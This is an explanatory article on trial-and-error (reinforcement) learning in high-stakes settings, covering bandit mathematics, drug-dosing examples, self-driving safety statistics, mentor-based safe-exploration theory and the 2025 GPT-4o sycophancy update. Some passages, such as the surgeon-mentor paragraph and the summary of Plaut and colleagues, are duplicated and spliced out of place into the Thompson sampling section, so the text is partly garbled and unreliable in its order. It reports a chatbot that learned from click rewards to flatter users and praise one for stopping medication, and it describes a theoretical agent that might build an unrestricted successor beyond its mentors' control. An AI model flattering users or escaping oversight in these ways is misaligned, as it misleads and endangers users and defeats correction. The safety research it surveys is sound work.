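# Trial-and-error learning by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the harm it can cause to people

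## What is trial-and-error learning, and where do people come into it?

In trial-and-error learning, which engineers call reinforcement learning, an AI system takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The system can learn without being told the right answer, as long as someone scores the results. Programs that learned this way have beaten the best human players at chess and Go.

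A bad move in Go has no consequences outside the game, but when an AI system chooses drug doses, steering commands or messages to real people, somebody bears the consequences of each error. Some of those errors come from actions the system takes largely to find out what they do.

### The learning loop

A hospital might use an AI system to set the weekly dose of a blood-thinning drug. Too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too high a dose leaves her at risk of a bleed. Each week the system receives the patient's situation, which consists of her age, weight, kidney function and latest blood test, and chooses an action, in this case a dose. A blood test a week later determines the reward, the number that the system is designed to increase. The reward might be 1 if the blood clots at the rate the doctors want and 0 if it does not. After each result, the system changes its policy,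 the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. A dose that earned a 1 for a seventy-year-old with weak kidneys becomes somewhat more likely for the next patient like her, and a dose that earned a 0 becomes less likely.

The reward shows how well the chosen dose worked, but not how well another dose would have worked. In *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015) treat this partial view as the defining feature of the bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. They use the medical trial as their model application, and treat the search for the right dose in early drug trials as a special case of the same problem.

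The hospital system learns online, meaning from the results of its own actions as they happen. It could instead learn offline, using only records of doses doctors have already given. Offline learning exposes no patient to a dose a machine picked as an experiment, but the records contain nothing about doses the doctors never tried.

### Why the learner has to explore

A simpler version of the example has only two doses. The standard dose works for 50 patients in 100 and the higher dose for 70 in 100, but nobody knows this yet. The system uses pure exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. It gives each dose to one patient, then always gives the dose with the better average so far.

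With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the patient on the standard dose does well and the patient on the higher dose does badly. The average for the standard dose then starts at 1 and drifts down towards 0.5, but never reaches 0. The average for the higher dose is 0, so the system never gives that dose again and its average never changes. If 100 hospitals installed this system, at least 15 or so would settle permanently on the worse dose because of how two patients happened to respond, and in each of those hospitals 20 of every 100 later patients would miss a good result.

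More testing at the start makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Burtini and colleagues describe a gambler who plays two slot machines five times each and then commits forever to the one that did better. A single lucky win can make the gambler choose the worse machine. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) gives an example where the same mistake can happen without luck. People choose one after another between two options, each of which gives the same result every time. The first person takes the option with the better reputation. If the result beats what people expect of the alternative, everyone afterwards takes the same option, and the alternative goes untried even if it is far better.

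The solution is exploration, which means taking an action whose effect is uncertain partly to learn from the result. In the crudest version, the system picks a dose at random for one patient in twenty. With two doses, half of those picks are the dose the system already favours, so one patient in forty gets the other one. In a hospital where the system is stuck on the standard dose, the higher dose would need about five more trials, on average, before its record overtook the standard dose's, which would take roughly 200 patients. After that, the system would mostly give the better dose.

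If the rate of random trials stays fixed, one patient in forty will keep getting the worse dose, even long after the evidence has become clear. That is 25 in every 1,000 patients, about five of whom do badly when the better dose would have worked. Designers can reduce this harm by lowering the rate over time or adjusting it based on the results so far. Some loss is unavoidable, and researchers use the term "regret" for the total loss during learning compared with always choosing the best option.

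Slivkins centres his analysis on how the burden of exploring falls on whoever tries the doubtful option, while most of the benefit goes to the many people who come later. A patient who considered only her own interests would therefore want the system to explore on other patients.

Random trials also take no account of danger. A doctor might consider either of the two doses above. But if the system had ten doses to choose from, one of them lethal, and picked at random for one patient in twenty, those random picks would give the lethal dose to about one patient in 200. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the common exploration rules either pick at random or treat untried actions optimistically, so they do nothing to avoid such cases. They added that more sophisticated rules, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, could do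 more damage than scattered random actions. But a little prior knowledge often helps a lot. Their example was someone who wants to learn about tigers, who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong action can do severe harm, nobody can undo that harm, and it falls on people who did not choose the risk. Each of these features is a matter of degree, and a setting can have some without the others. An online shop that tests two colours for a button has none of them. A learning helicopter that crashes in an empty field is destroyed but hurts nobody. The blood-thinner system can have all three features.

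The severity of a mistake depends on the setting. Amodei and colleagues contrast a video game, where the worst outcome is a lost score or some damage to a character, with machines that can wreck property or get permanently stuck.

Irreversible harm, such as death or lasting injury, undermines trial and error, which assumes that there will be another trial in which to use the lesson. If a patient dies of a bleed, the improved policy can help only later patients. A system with no prior knowledge of a drug and no records to learn from has to give a fatal dose to find out that it is fatal.

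People exposed to trial-and-error learning differ in whether they agreed to the risk. A volunteer who has read the consent form and joined a drug trial has accepted it, unlike a driver in the lane next to a car that is still learning. Hospital patients are often somewhere in between, because they agreed to treatment but perhaps not to having it chosen at random.

### Harm from exploration and ordinary error

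A system can still make mistakes after it has stopped learning. Suppose the developers freeze the dosing policy so that it no longer changes, and a nurse then enters a patient's weight in pounds where the form asks for kilograms. The resulting overdose has nothing to do with learning. As a rough test, harm comes from exploration if the system took the action partly for the information, and is an ordinary error if the system would have taken the same action even if nobody could learn anything from the result.

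Amodei and colleagues make a similar distinction using a fictional cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way because its reward doesn't account for vases. Its designers gave it the wrong goal, so even perfect learning would not stop it from knocking over vases. A robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways of mopping may have the right goal but not yet have learned that outlets are dangerous.

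The distinction matters because better reward design does little to prevent accidents like the one with the mop, and banning experiments does nothing to prevent accidents like the one with the vase. But the two kinds of harm are harder to separate early in learning. The system that got stuck on the standard dose was exploiting, so by the test above its bad results are ordinary errors, yet they happened because it had explored too little. A hospital that forbids all exploration will therefore still have patients who are harmed because nobody knows which treatment is better, and they are harder to identify because no single decision distinguishes them.

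### Four ways people enter the loop

Patients and users come into trial-and-error learning through the reward, which measures what happens to them. In the dosing example the measure is a blood test, but it can be more intimate. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, suggest that an assistant could learn which medication to recommend from the user's own reports of how much a headache hurts. When such a system tries a medication that works poorly, the user is harmed by the same pain that the system learns from.

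Raters judge an action instead of living with its consequences. A pharmacist, for example, might score a system's proposed doses on paper before any patient takes one. Chatbot developers do the same when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on their choices. This role is much safer because a terrible proposal can get a low score without reaching a patient. According to Silver and Sutton, however, it limits how well a system can perform, because a system that learns from experts' opinions cannot discover a strategy that the experts undervalue.

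Bystanders are people within reach of the system's trials who are neither its users nor enrolled participants. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing whether learning robots keep within safety limits, it gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts. The arm might begin by flailing at random, and it could hit people who work nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this. OpenAI noted that such simple physical measures will not always be possible for systems that work in a wider range of conditions, and a car on a public road is one such system.

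Strangers are the people an agent reaches while it is still in training, which its developers may regard as practice. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or using a web browser.) An agent learning to manage prescriptions through a live internet connection might email a real pharmacy because sending email is one of the actions available to it. The pharmacist who fills that order is not a user or a bystander near a machine, and does not know that a training run exists. Nobody can ask for strangers' consent in advance if the developers did not expect to involve them.

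### From two treatments to AI safety

The mathematics of the problem predates computers. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, worked out how to calculate the chance that one success rate is higher than another from two small samples. He worked in the pathology department at Yale and said he was interested in planning research. He argued that data, "however meagre", could properly guide people who had to act before they could collect more.

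Under the method now named after Thompson, each patient gets a treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one. In the example of the hospital that got stuck, the standard dose had one success and the higher dose had one failure. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the higher dose is better is one in six. Thompson's method therefore gives the next patient the higher dose with probability one in six, and adjusts that probability as results come in, whereas the exploiting system never uses the higher dose again. Jacko (2018) credits Thompson with the first formulation of the bandit problem in the academic literature, and notes that his procedure yields better expected outcomes than splitting patients equally between two treatments. According to Slivkins, the early work on bandits had an ethical motive, which was to get useful data from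 a medical trial while harming as few patients as possible.

The subject became a named problem in AI safety in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley included "safe exploration" in a list of five practical research problems about accidents. It already had a sizable literature, and they called it arguably the most studied problem on their list. They worried that hand-written safeguards would not scale to more complex systems. The designers of a robot helicopter can write a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too near the ground, because they know in advance the few things that can go wrong. But nobody can list everything that could go wrong when an agent runs a power grid.

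Interest has grown since then because some prominent researchers want far more learning of this kind, including outside the laboratory. Two of them are David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton argue that today's language models learn mostly from what people have written, that high-quality human data is running out, and that imitation cannot produce knowledge that no human has. They say the next systems should therefore learn from their own experience over months or years, with rewards that come from the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. An individual step "may even be detrimental in the short term" if it serves the long-term goal. Investors seem interested too. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly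 raised about one billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website.

Among the four roles, Silver and Sutton would move people from rating an AI system's actions to living with the consequences. Their best evidence comes from mathematics, where a failed attempt hurts nobody. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error against software that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier trial-and-error systems never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality, and the health assistants in their examples would have to do so while people were using them.

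They also accept that experiential learning increases some safety risks, since people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for long periods. But they see benefits too. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change course, and its developers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward. When the harm is mild and reversible, both are advantages over a system that no longer learns. Neither does much for the patient with the bleed, because the correction comes only after the harm. They also suggest that learning in the physical world will be slow, as drug trials are, and that this may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. That holds for drugs, but an agent that learns by sending messages or running code can get its results in seconds.

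## How much harm must a system risk in order to learn?

An agent that gets its results in seconds makes its mistakes sooner than a drug trial does, but it does not necessarily need fewer mistakes to learn. The number it needs depends on the consequences of each mistake. If the agent can continue after every mistake, statisticians can estimate the minimum number it needs, which is lower than most people would guess. Learning about rare harm takes far more trials. If a single mistake can end the attempt, trial and error alone offers no useful guarantee.

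### When the learner can carry on

Suppose a hospital will treat 10,000 patients for the same dangerous illness. Seventy in 100 survive on one treatment and 50 in 100 on the other, but nobody knows which is which. This is a bandit problem. In the standard version, described in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), each option's odds never change and do not depend on earlier choices. Errors here are recoverable only for the learner, which is the hospital. A patient's death is permanent, but the hospital goes on treating people, and the next patient's chances are as good as before.

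Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give a formula for the average regret. With two treatments it reduces to

R(T) = (q − p) × E[N(T)]

where T is the number of patients so far, q and p are the survival rates on the better and worse treatments, and E[N(T)] is the average number of patients who have had the worse one. Here q − p is 0.2, so every five patients on the worse treatment add one expected death.

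Counting deaths could not reveal this loss. Even if all 10,000 patients had the better treatment, about 3,000 would die, and chance alone would typically move that total by around 46 in either direction. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer to compare averages partly because such fluctuations would otherwise obscure the loss caused by learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe how a computer carries out Thompson's method, now known as Thompson sampling. The system keeps a probability distribution over each treatment's possible survival rates, starting with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. When a patient arrives, the system draws one rate at random from each distribution and gives the patient the treatment with the higher draw. It then waits for the result and updates that treatment's distribution. If S of the N patients on a treatment have survived, the new distribution is Beta(S + 1, N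 − S + 1), a curve that peaks at the observed survival rate and gets narrower as N grows.

The mentor also does not have to recognise danger. An experienced surgeon might never make a certain disastrous series of cuts because no surgeon operates that way, yet might not recognise the danger if a machine began to make them. If the mentor can recognise danger in time, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent act and have the mentor veto dangerous actions.

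Asking for help also takes up the helper's time, and a doctor who has to approve every dose might as well choose it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often a learner has to ask. In its model, the learner faces a new case at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's. The learner never sees the chance attached to each action, because a patient's survival does not show how risky the dose was.

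Their negative result applies to any learner whose rate of asking the mentor falls towards zero. In the worst case, such a learner's regret approaches 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

If 7 of 10 patients have survived on one treatment and 5 of 10 on the other, the two curves overlap a lot, and the next patient has a 19% chance of getting the treatment that looks worse. If the counts are 70 of 100 and 50 of 100, the chance is about one in 600. The overlap between the curves sets the rate of exploration, so nobody has to choose it. If the favoured treatment starts to do badly, the curves overlap more and the system tests the other treatment more often.

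There is a limit to how much any cleverer rule could improve on this. In 1985 the statisticians Lai and Robbins proved that every reasonable strategy must keep giving some patients the worse treatment. In symbols, as T grows without end,

lim inf E[N(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / K(p, q)

where K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The number of patients on the worse treatment must eventually grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of patients, divided by K. K, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily the worse treatment's results can be told apart from those of a treatment as good as the better one. A "reasonable" strategy is one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the true survival rates are. Without this condition the bound would be false, since a hospital that always uses treatment A has no regret if A is better.

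The logarithm comes from the need to guard against bad luck. Suppose n patients have had the treatment that looks worse, and half of them survived. It might be the better treatment, with a true survival rate a little above 70%, and have had a run of bad results. The chance of such a run shrinks roughly like e^(−nK). If the system stops testing after such a run, it will give the inferior treatment to nearly everyone from then on, and the loss will grow in proportion to T. To keep the expected loss from growing that fast, the system has to keep testing until the chance of this mistake is down to about 1/T, which happens when n reaches about ln T / K.

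For survival rates of 50% and 70%, K is about 0.087, so the bound is about 11.5 × ln T. With 10,000 patients, ln T is 9.2, so about 106 patients get the worse treatment, and about 21 of those patients die but would have lived on the better one. If the hospital split the 10,000 patients evenly between the two treatments, there would be 1,000 extra deaths.

The bound also grows very slowly. Each tenfold increase in the number of patients adds about 26 patients on the worse treatment and five extra deaths, so a million patients would mean about 32 extra deaths. The fixed rate of random exploration described earlier, which keeps giving one patient in forty the worse treatment, would lead to 5,000 extra deaths among a million patients.

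The figure of 21 is only a rough guide, because the bound is asymptotic. It describes the long run and is not an exact minimum for any particular number of patients. According to *KL-UCB-switch* (2018), the next term in the bound subtracts an amount of order ln ln T. With 10,000 patients, ln ln T is about 2.2, roughly a quarter of ln T, so the true minimum could be noticeably lower. If the survival rates were 70% and 69%, the formula would put nearly 39,000 patients on the worse treatment, which is more than the 10,000 in total, so the bound would be meaningless for a group of that size. The stakes would also be lower, though, since giving everybody the worse treatment would cause only 100 more deaths than giving everybody the better one.

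The bound also doesn't show that a real method does this well. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling reaches the bound in the long run when each result is a success or a failure, which settled a question open since 1933. But their guarantee for a finite number of patients adds several constants. In this example, if the leading term is to be within 10% of the minimum, one of these constants alone is about 2,500 patients.

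The UCB1 rule has a more useful guarantee. It takes each treatment's average survival so far, adds a bonus that is larger when fewer patients have had that treatment, and picks the treatment with the higher total. By the formula that Burtini and colleagues give, the expected number of extra deaths under UCB1 in this example is at most about 369, and may well be lower. Theory therefore supports an estimate of tens or low hundreds of extra deaths from learning.

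Comparing these methods with an even split also overstates their advantage, because no sensible hospital would keep splitting patients evenly once the answer was obvious. It could give each treatment to 100 patients and then switch everyone to the one that did better. On average, this would cause 20 extra deaths during the test and about three more from the roughly one-in-600 chance of choosing the worse treatment. The total of 23 is close to the bound, but only because 100 patients per treatment suits a gap of 20 percentage points. If the survival rates were 70% and 65%, the same test would choose the worse treatment more than one time in five, and the expected number of extra deaths would be about 115. Thompson sampling does not require the hospital to know the gap in advance.

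Averages can hide terrible individual cases. The one hospital in 600 that chose the wrong option would have nearly 2,000 extra deaths. Burtini and colleagues argue that a rule whose results vary widely can be unacceptable in practice, especially in medicine, even if its average regret is as low as possible.

They also point out that most of this theory assumes that each result arrives before the next choice, but a medical treatment may take months to show its effect. Suppose the hospital treats 500 patients before it learns whether the first one survived. With no results to guide it, it will on average give half of them the worse treatment, and 50 more patients will die than if everyone had received the better one. That is more than twice the figure from the bound.

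### When harm is rare

The hospital can learn quickly because death is common on both treatments, so each patient's result is informative. A side effect that kills one patient in several thousand is much harder to learn about, because most trials of reasonable size will not include a single case.

A simple calculation known as the rule of three shows how little a clean record proves. If the true risk of death is p per patient, the chance of seeing no deaths among n patients is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take as the 95% upper limit the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

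(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. A drug that has killed none of its first 300 patients could therefore still have a death rate of 1 in 100. If doctors then gave it to 100,000 people, a death rate that high would kill about 1,000 of them.

In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by the American rate) without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

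Over those 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average and would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. A fleet ten times as dangerous would cause about 30 deaths if nobody stopped it. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about one time in four, because a single fatal crash is enough to fail.

Measuring how dangerous the cars are takes even more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20% either way, with 95% confidence, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They calculated that the fleets of 2016 would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence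 about deaths and injuries.

Less severe events can provide evidence sooner. Human drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher. But injury rates are weak evidence about deaths unless the same kinds of failure cause both. For example, a car that rarely has low-speed collisions might still fail to detect a lorry across a motorway.

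The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same. A system that is still learning keeps changing its policy, so a clean record from last month's policy might not apply to this month's. Developers can freeze the policy and test it, but then it stops improving. If they let it keep learning, some of their evidence will always come from earlier versions of the policy.

### When one error is final

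Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being safe, and a single unsafe one causes an irreversible catastrophe. The chance that all 10,000 are safe is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. For that chance to be 99%, the risk per decision would have to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, the developers would need about three million decisions without a catastrophe to confirm that the risk was that low.

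Low regret does not protect against irreversible losses, because regret adds up losses and lets a learner make up for early ones. A bandit algorithm can lose 100 patients early on and still have an excellent average after a million patients. When one loss is final, the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so good decisions later cannot undo the effect of an early risk.

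Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved how badly trial and error can turn out for a learner that knows nothing in advance. They studied agents guaranteed to become "asymptotically optimal" in any environment that a computer program could describe. Such an agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as possible inside the trap.

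They showed that, for any event, an agent of this kind will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some dangerous sequence of actions 50 times with bad results and never tries it again. In some possible environment, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, but the 51st attempt would have brought the maximum reward forever. The agent does badly in that environment. Since the guarantee covers every environment, the agent has to make the 51st attempt and, by the same argument, every later one. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of causing destruction, endless attempts make destruction certain.

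The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance and that opportunities for the event keep recurring. It also assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had found such a "heaven" could stop exploring. The theorem puts no limit on when the destruction happens, so it could come on the first day or after a billion years.

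Cohen and colleagues were mainly interested in the agent's survival, but their theorem covers any event, including a patient's death. A dosing agent of this type would eventually give every dose it could, including a lethal one, unless the lethal dose became inaccessible. They describe losing access to destruction as a serious loss of capacity, and note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as dangerous. But patients are better off if the agent can't give a lethal dose. The theorem is as much a reason to limit what the agent can do as it is a reason to avoid exploration.

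An agent can also avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. An agent that weighs the likely benefits of exploring against the costs can also leave some possibilities untested. In their example, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one gives 0 at first but might start to give 1 at some unknown time. Initially, trying the unfamiliar action once has an expected value of 0.59, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the value of trying again is below 0.46, so the agent never does. It might miss something better, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what happens to agents that keep trying.

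### Learning from a mentor

People usually learn about deadly things from somebody who already knows, rather than by trying them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all its exploring to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action while it watches what happens. The rest of the time, it does whatever looks best on the evidence so far. They proved that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that try everything.

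The mentor has to be safe, but it does not have to be especially good at the task or able to recognise danger. For example, an experienced surgeon might never make a certain disastrous series of cuts because no surgeon operates that way, yet might fail to spot the danger if a machine began to make them. If the mentor can spot danger in time, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to let the agent act and have the mentor veto dangerous actions.

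A system that asks for help too often is of little use, since a doctor who has to approve every dose might as well choose it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) investigated how often a learner has to ask. In their model, the learner faces a new case at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of getting through the whole period without catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's. The learner never sees the chances, just as a patient's survival doesn't show how risky a dose was.

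The negative result applies to any learner that asks its mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero. In the worst case, the learner's regret approaches 1, which means that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause it.

The proof divides a range of cases into many narrow bands. Suppose the cases are patients ordered by kidney function, with 10,000 bands and two possible doses. In each band one dose is safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which dose is safe varies from band to band with no pattern. The learner treats a million patients and asks which dose is safe for 1,000 of them. That leaves at least 9,000 bands in which it has asked about no one and can only guess. It will choose the wrong dose for about 450,000 patients, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each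 time. Although no single decision carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, its chance of treating all the patients without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues also proved a positive result under extra assumptions. They assume that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, which they call local generalisation. In symbols,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′)

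where x and x′ are two cases, m is the mentor's choice of action, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and L is a constant. The patients in the 10,000 bands satisfy this condition, so it cannot be enough by itself.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known family of policies too limited to fit every possible pattern of decisions. For example, the policy "give the higher dose if kidney function is above some threshold" is learnable as long as patients do not arrive in an order designed to mislead the learner. A policy is not learnable if the dose switches unpredictably across an ever-growing number of bands of kidney function.

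Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues found an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of cases grows. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. Occasionally, it asks the mentor about a random case and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. For each new patient, it uses the weights to pick a policy. It gives the dose that policy proposes if the mentor has given that dose to a sufficiently similar patient, and otherwise asks the mentor. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

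However, the rate of asking may fall very slowly. Their upper limit on this rate shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a case. The blood-thinner system had four features: age, weight, kidney function and latest blood test. With n = 4, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the limit takes about 260,000 times as many patients. A real system could ask much less often than the limit, but a hospital could not count on the doctor's workload dropping within any useful period.

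A dosing system could avoid catastrophe by never giving a fatal dose and still treat patients poorly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn high rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. The paper starts from a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell them apart beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good result on its own, but asking a mentor one question solves the problem.

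Under similar assumptions, they proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero. Their measure is stricter than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and chose their own actions. An agent that does its best after falling into a trap therefore still counts as a failure.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that has a reason to avoid unfamiliar actions. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent predicts that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might lose it a great deal. Whenever its predicted future reward drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of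 receiving −L forever is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance that one of these random periods starts at a given step falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over the first T steps. They also proved that, if L is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never cause an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program's length. Extending this guarantee to a catastrophe that takes a long description, as many medical ones might, would require an enormous L and therefore an extremely cautious agent.

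The agent exists only as mathematics, and no computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are still needed to find out whether an approximation could be both safe and useful. They acknowledge other weaknesses. The agent cannot tell good new actions from bad ones, so it avoids both. It is only as safe as its mentors. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

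### How far the worst case applies

The negative theorems concern learners that know almost nothing at the start, and nobody would build a dosing system like that. Pharmacologists know roughly which doses of a blood thinner are dangerous, and programmers can limit the dose before the first patient arrives. Plaut and colleagues (2025) list this kind of prior knowledge among the known ways to escape "Heaven or Hell". In some research the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, and in other work it knows one completely safe policy. With either kind of knowledge, a dosing system doesn't have to give a patient a lethal dose to learn that it is lethal. If doctors would seriously consider all the remaining doses, the problem looks much more like the bandit problem.

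Cohen and colleagues reply that they chose very general environments because they wanted to understand advanced agents in the real world, where no one has a complete list of the possible states and dangers. They regard safe exploration as a fundamental problem that will not go away easily, even though self-driving cars may crash less as the technology improves.

This point applies more strongly to some systems than to others. A dosing system chooses among a few doses of a drug that people have studied for decades. An agent with an internet connection can do so many things that its developers cannot list all the harmful ones beforehand. But even a well-studied drug can interact with a new one in a way nobody has recorded, and a dose limit set for the old drug alone may then be too high.

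The 10,000 unpredictable bands are also unlike most of medicine, where the right dose tends to change gradually with kidney function. The greater danger probably comes from factors the system does not record. Two patients might match on age, weight, kidney function and blood test, but only one takes an antibiotic that strengthens the blood thinner. A similarity check on those four features would treat them as the same case, and a dose that was safe for the other patient could make the one on the antibiotic bleed. The guarantee would not cover that patient, because it holds only if cases that look similar to the system carry similar risks.

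The positive results also require a safe mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application. Blood-thinner dosing easily meets this requirement, since doctors do it every day. The systems that Silver and Sutton hope for would have more trouble meeting it, because they are supposed to discover strategies that no human knows. An agent can sometimes outperform its mentors by making better use of what they have shown it, as Mentee did. But Ebtekar and Cohen concede that if an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, their agent may also be unable to reach it. No mentor can vouch for a treatment that no doctor has tried, so the first patient to take it would have to do so without that assurance.

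## Has learning by trial and error already harmed people?

The dosing system that learns on hospital patients is imaginary. Apart from deaths in road tests of self-driving cars, the best-documented real cases involve chatbots that learned from their users' reactions, and AI agents that reached strangers' websites and computers while companies were training or testing the agents.

The evidence of harm varies from case to case. In some cases, the company responsible has confirmed harm, such as stolen data. In others, the system did something that could have hurt somebody but apparently didn't. In a few, somebody was seriously harmed, but the link to the AI system is only alleged.

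### A chatbot that learned to flatter

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they wrote. The BBC reported that one user told the chatbot they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

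In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree.) Users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each of ChatGPT's answers, and the update added a reward based on those clicks. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It did not work out how much of the effect came from the clicks rather than the other changes, which included how the model used its memory of past conversations.

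This learning loop was slower than the one in the dosing example. OpenAI collected the clicks first and trained on them later, so it did not design any single answer as an experiment. But users supplied the reward and were then subject to the resulting policy.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and none of the tests it relied on for that decision measured sycophancy.

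About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so the update could have harmed many people even if the chance of harming any one user was tiny. It put users at risk, but nobody has shown that it injured a particular person.

Plaintiffs have made more serious claims in lawsuits about GPT-4o as a whole. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued OpenAI and alleged that the chatbot's design, including its tendency to agree with users, had contributed to his death. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so that update could not have contributed, and nobody has shown that training on users' clicks shaped the version he used.

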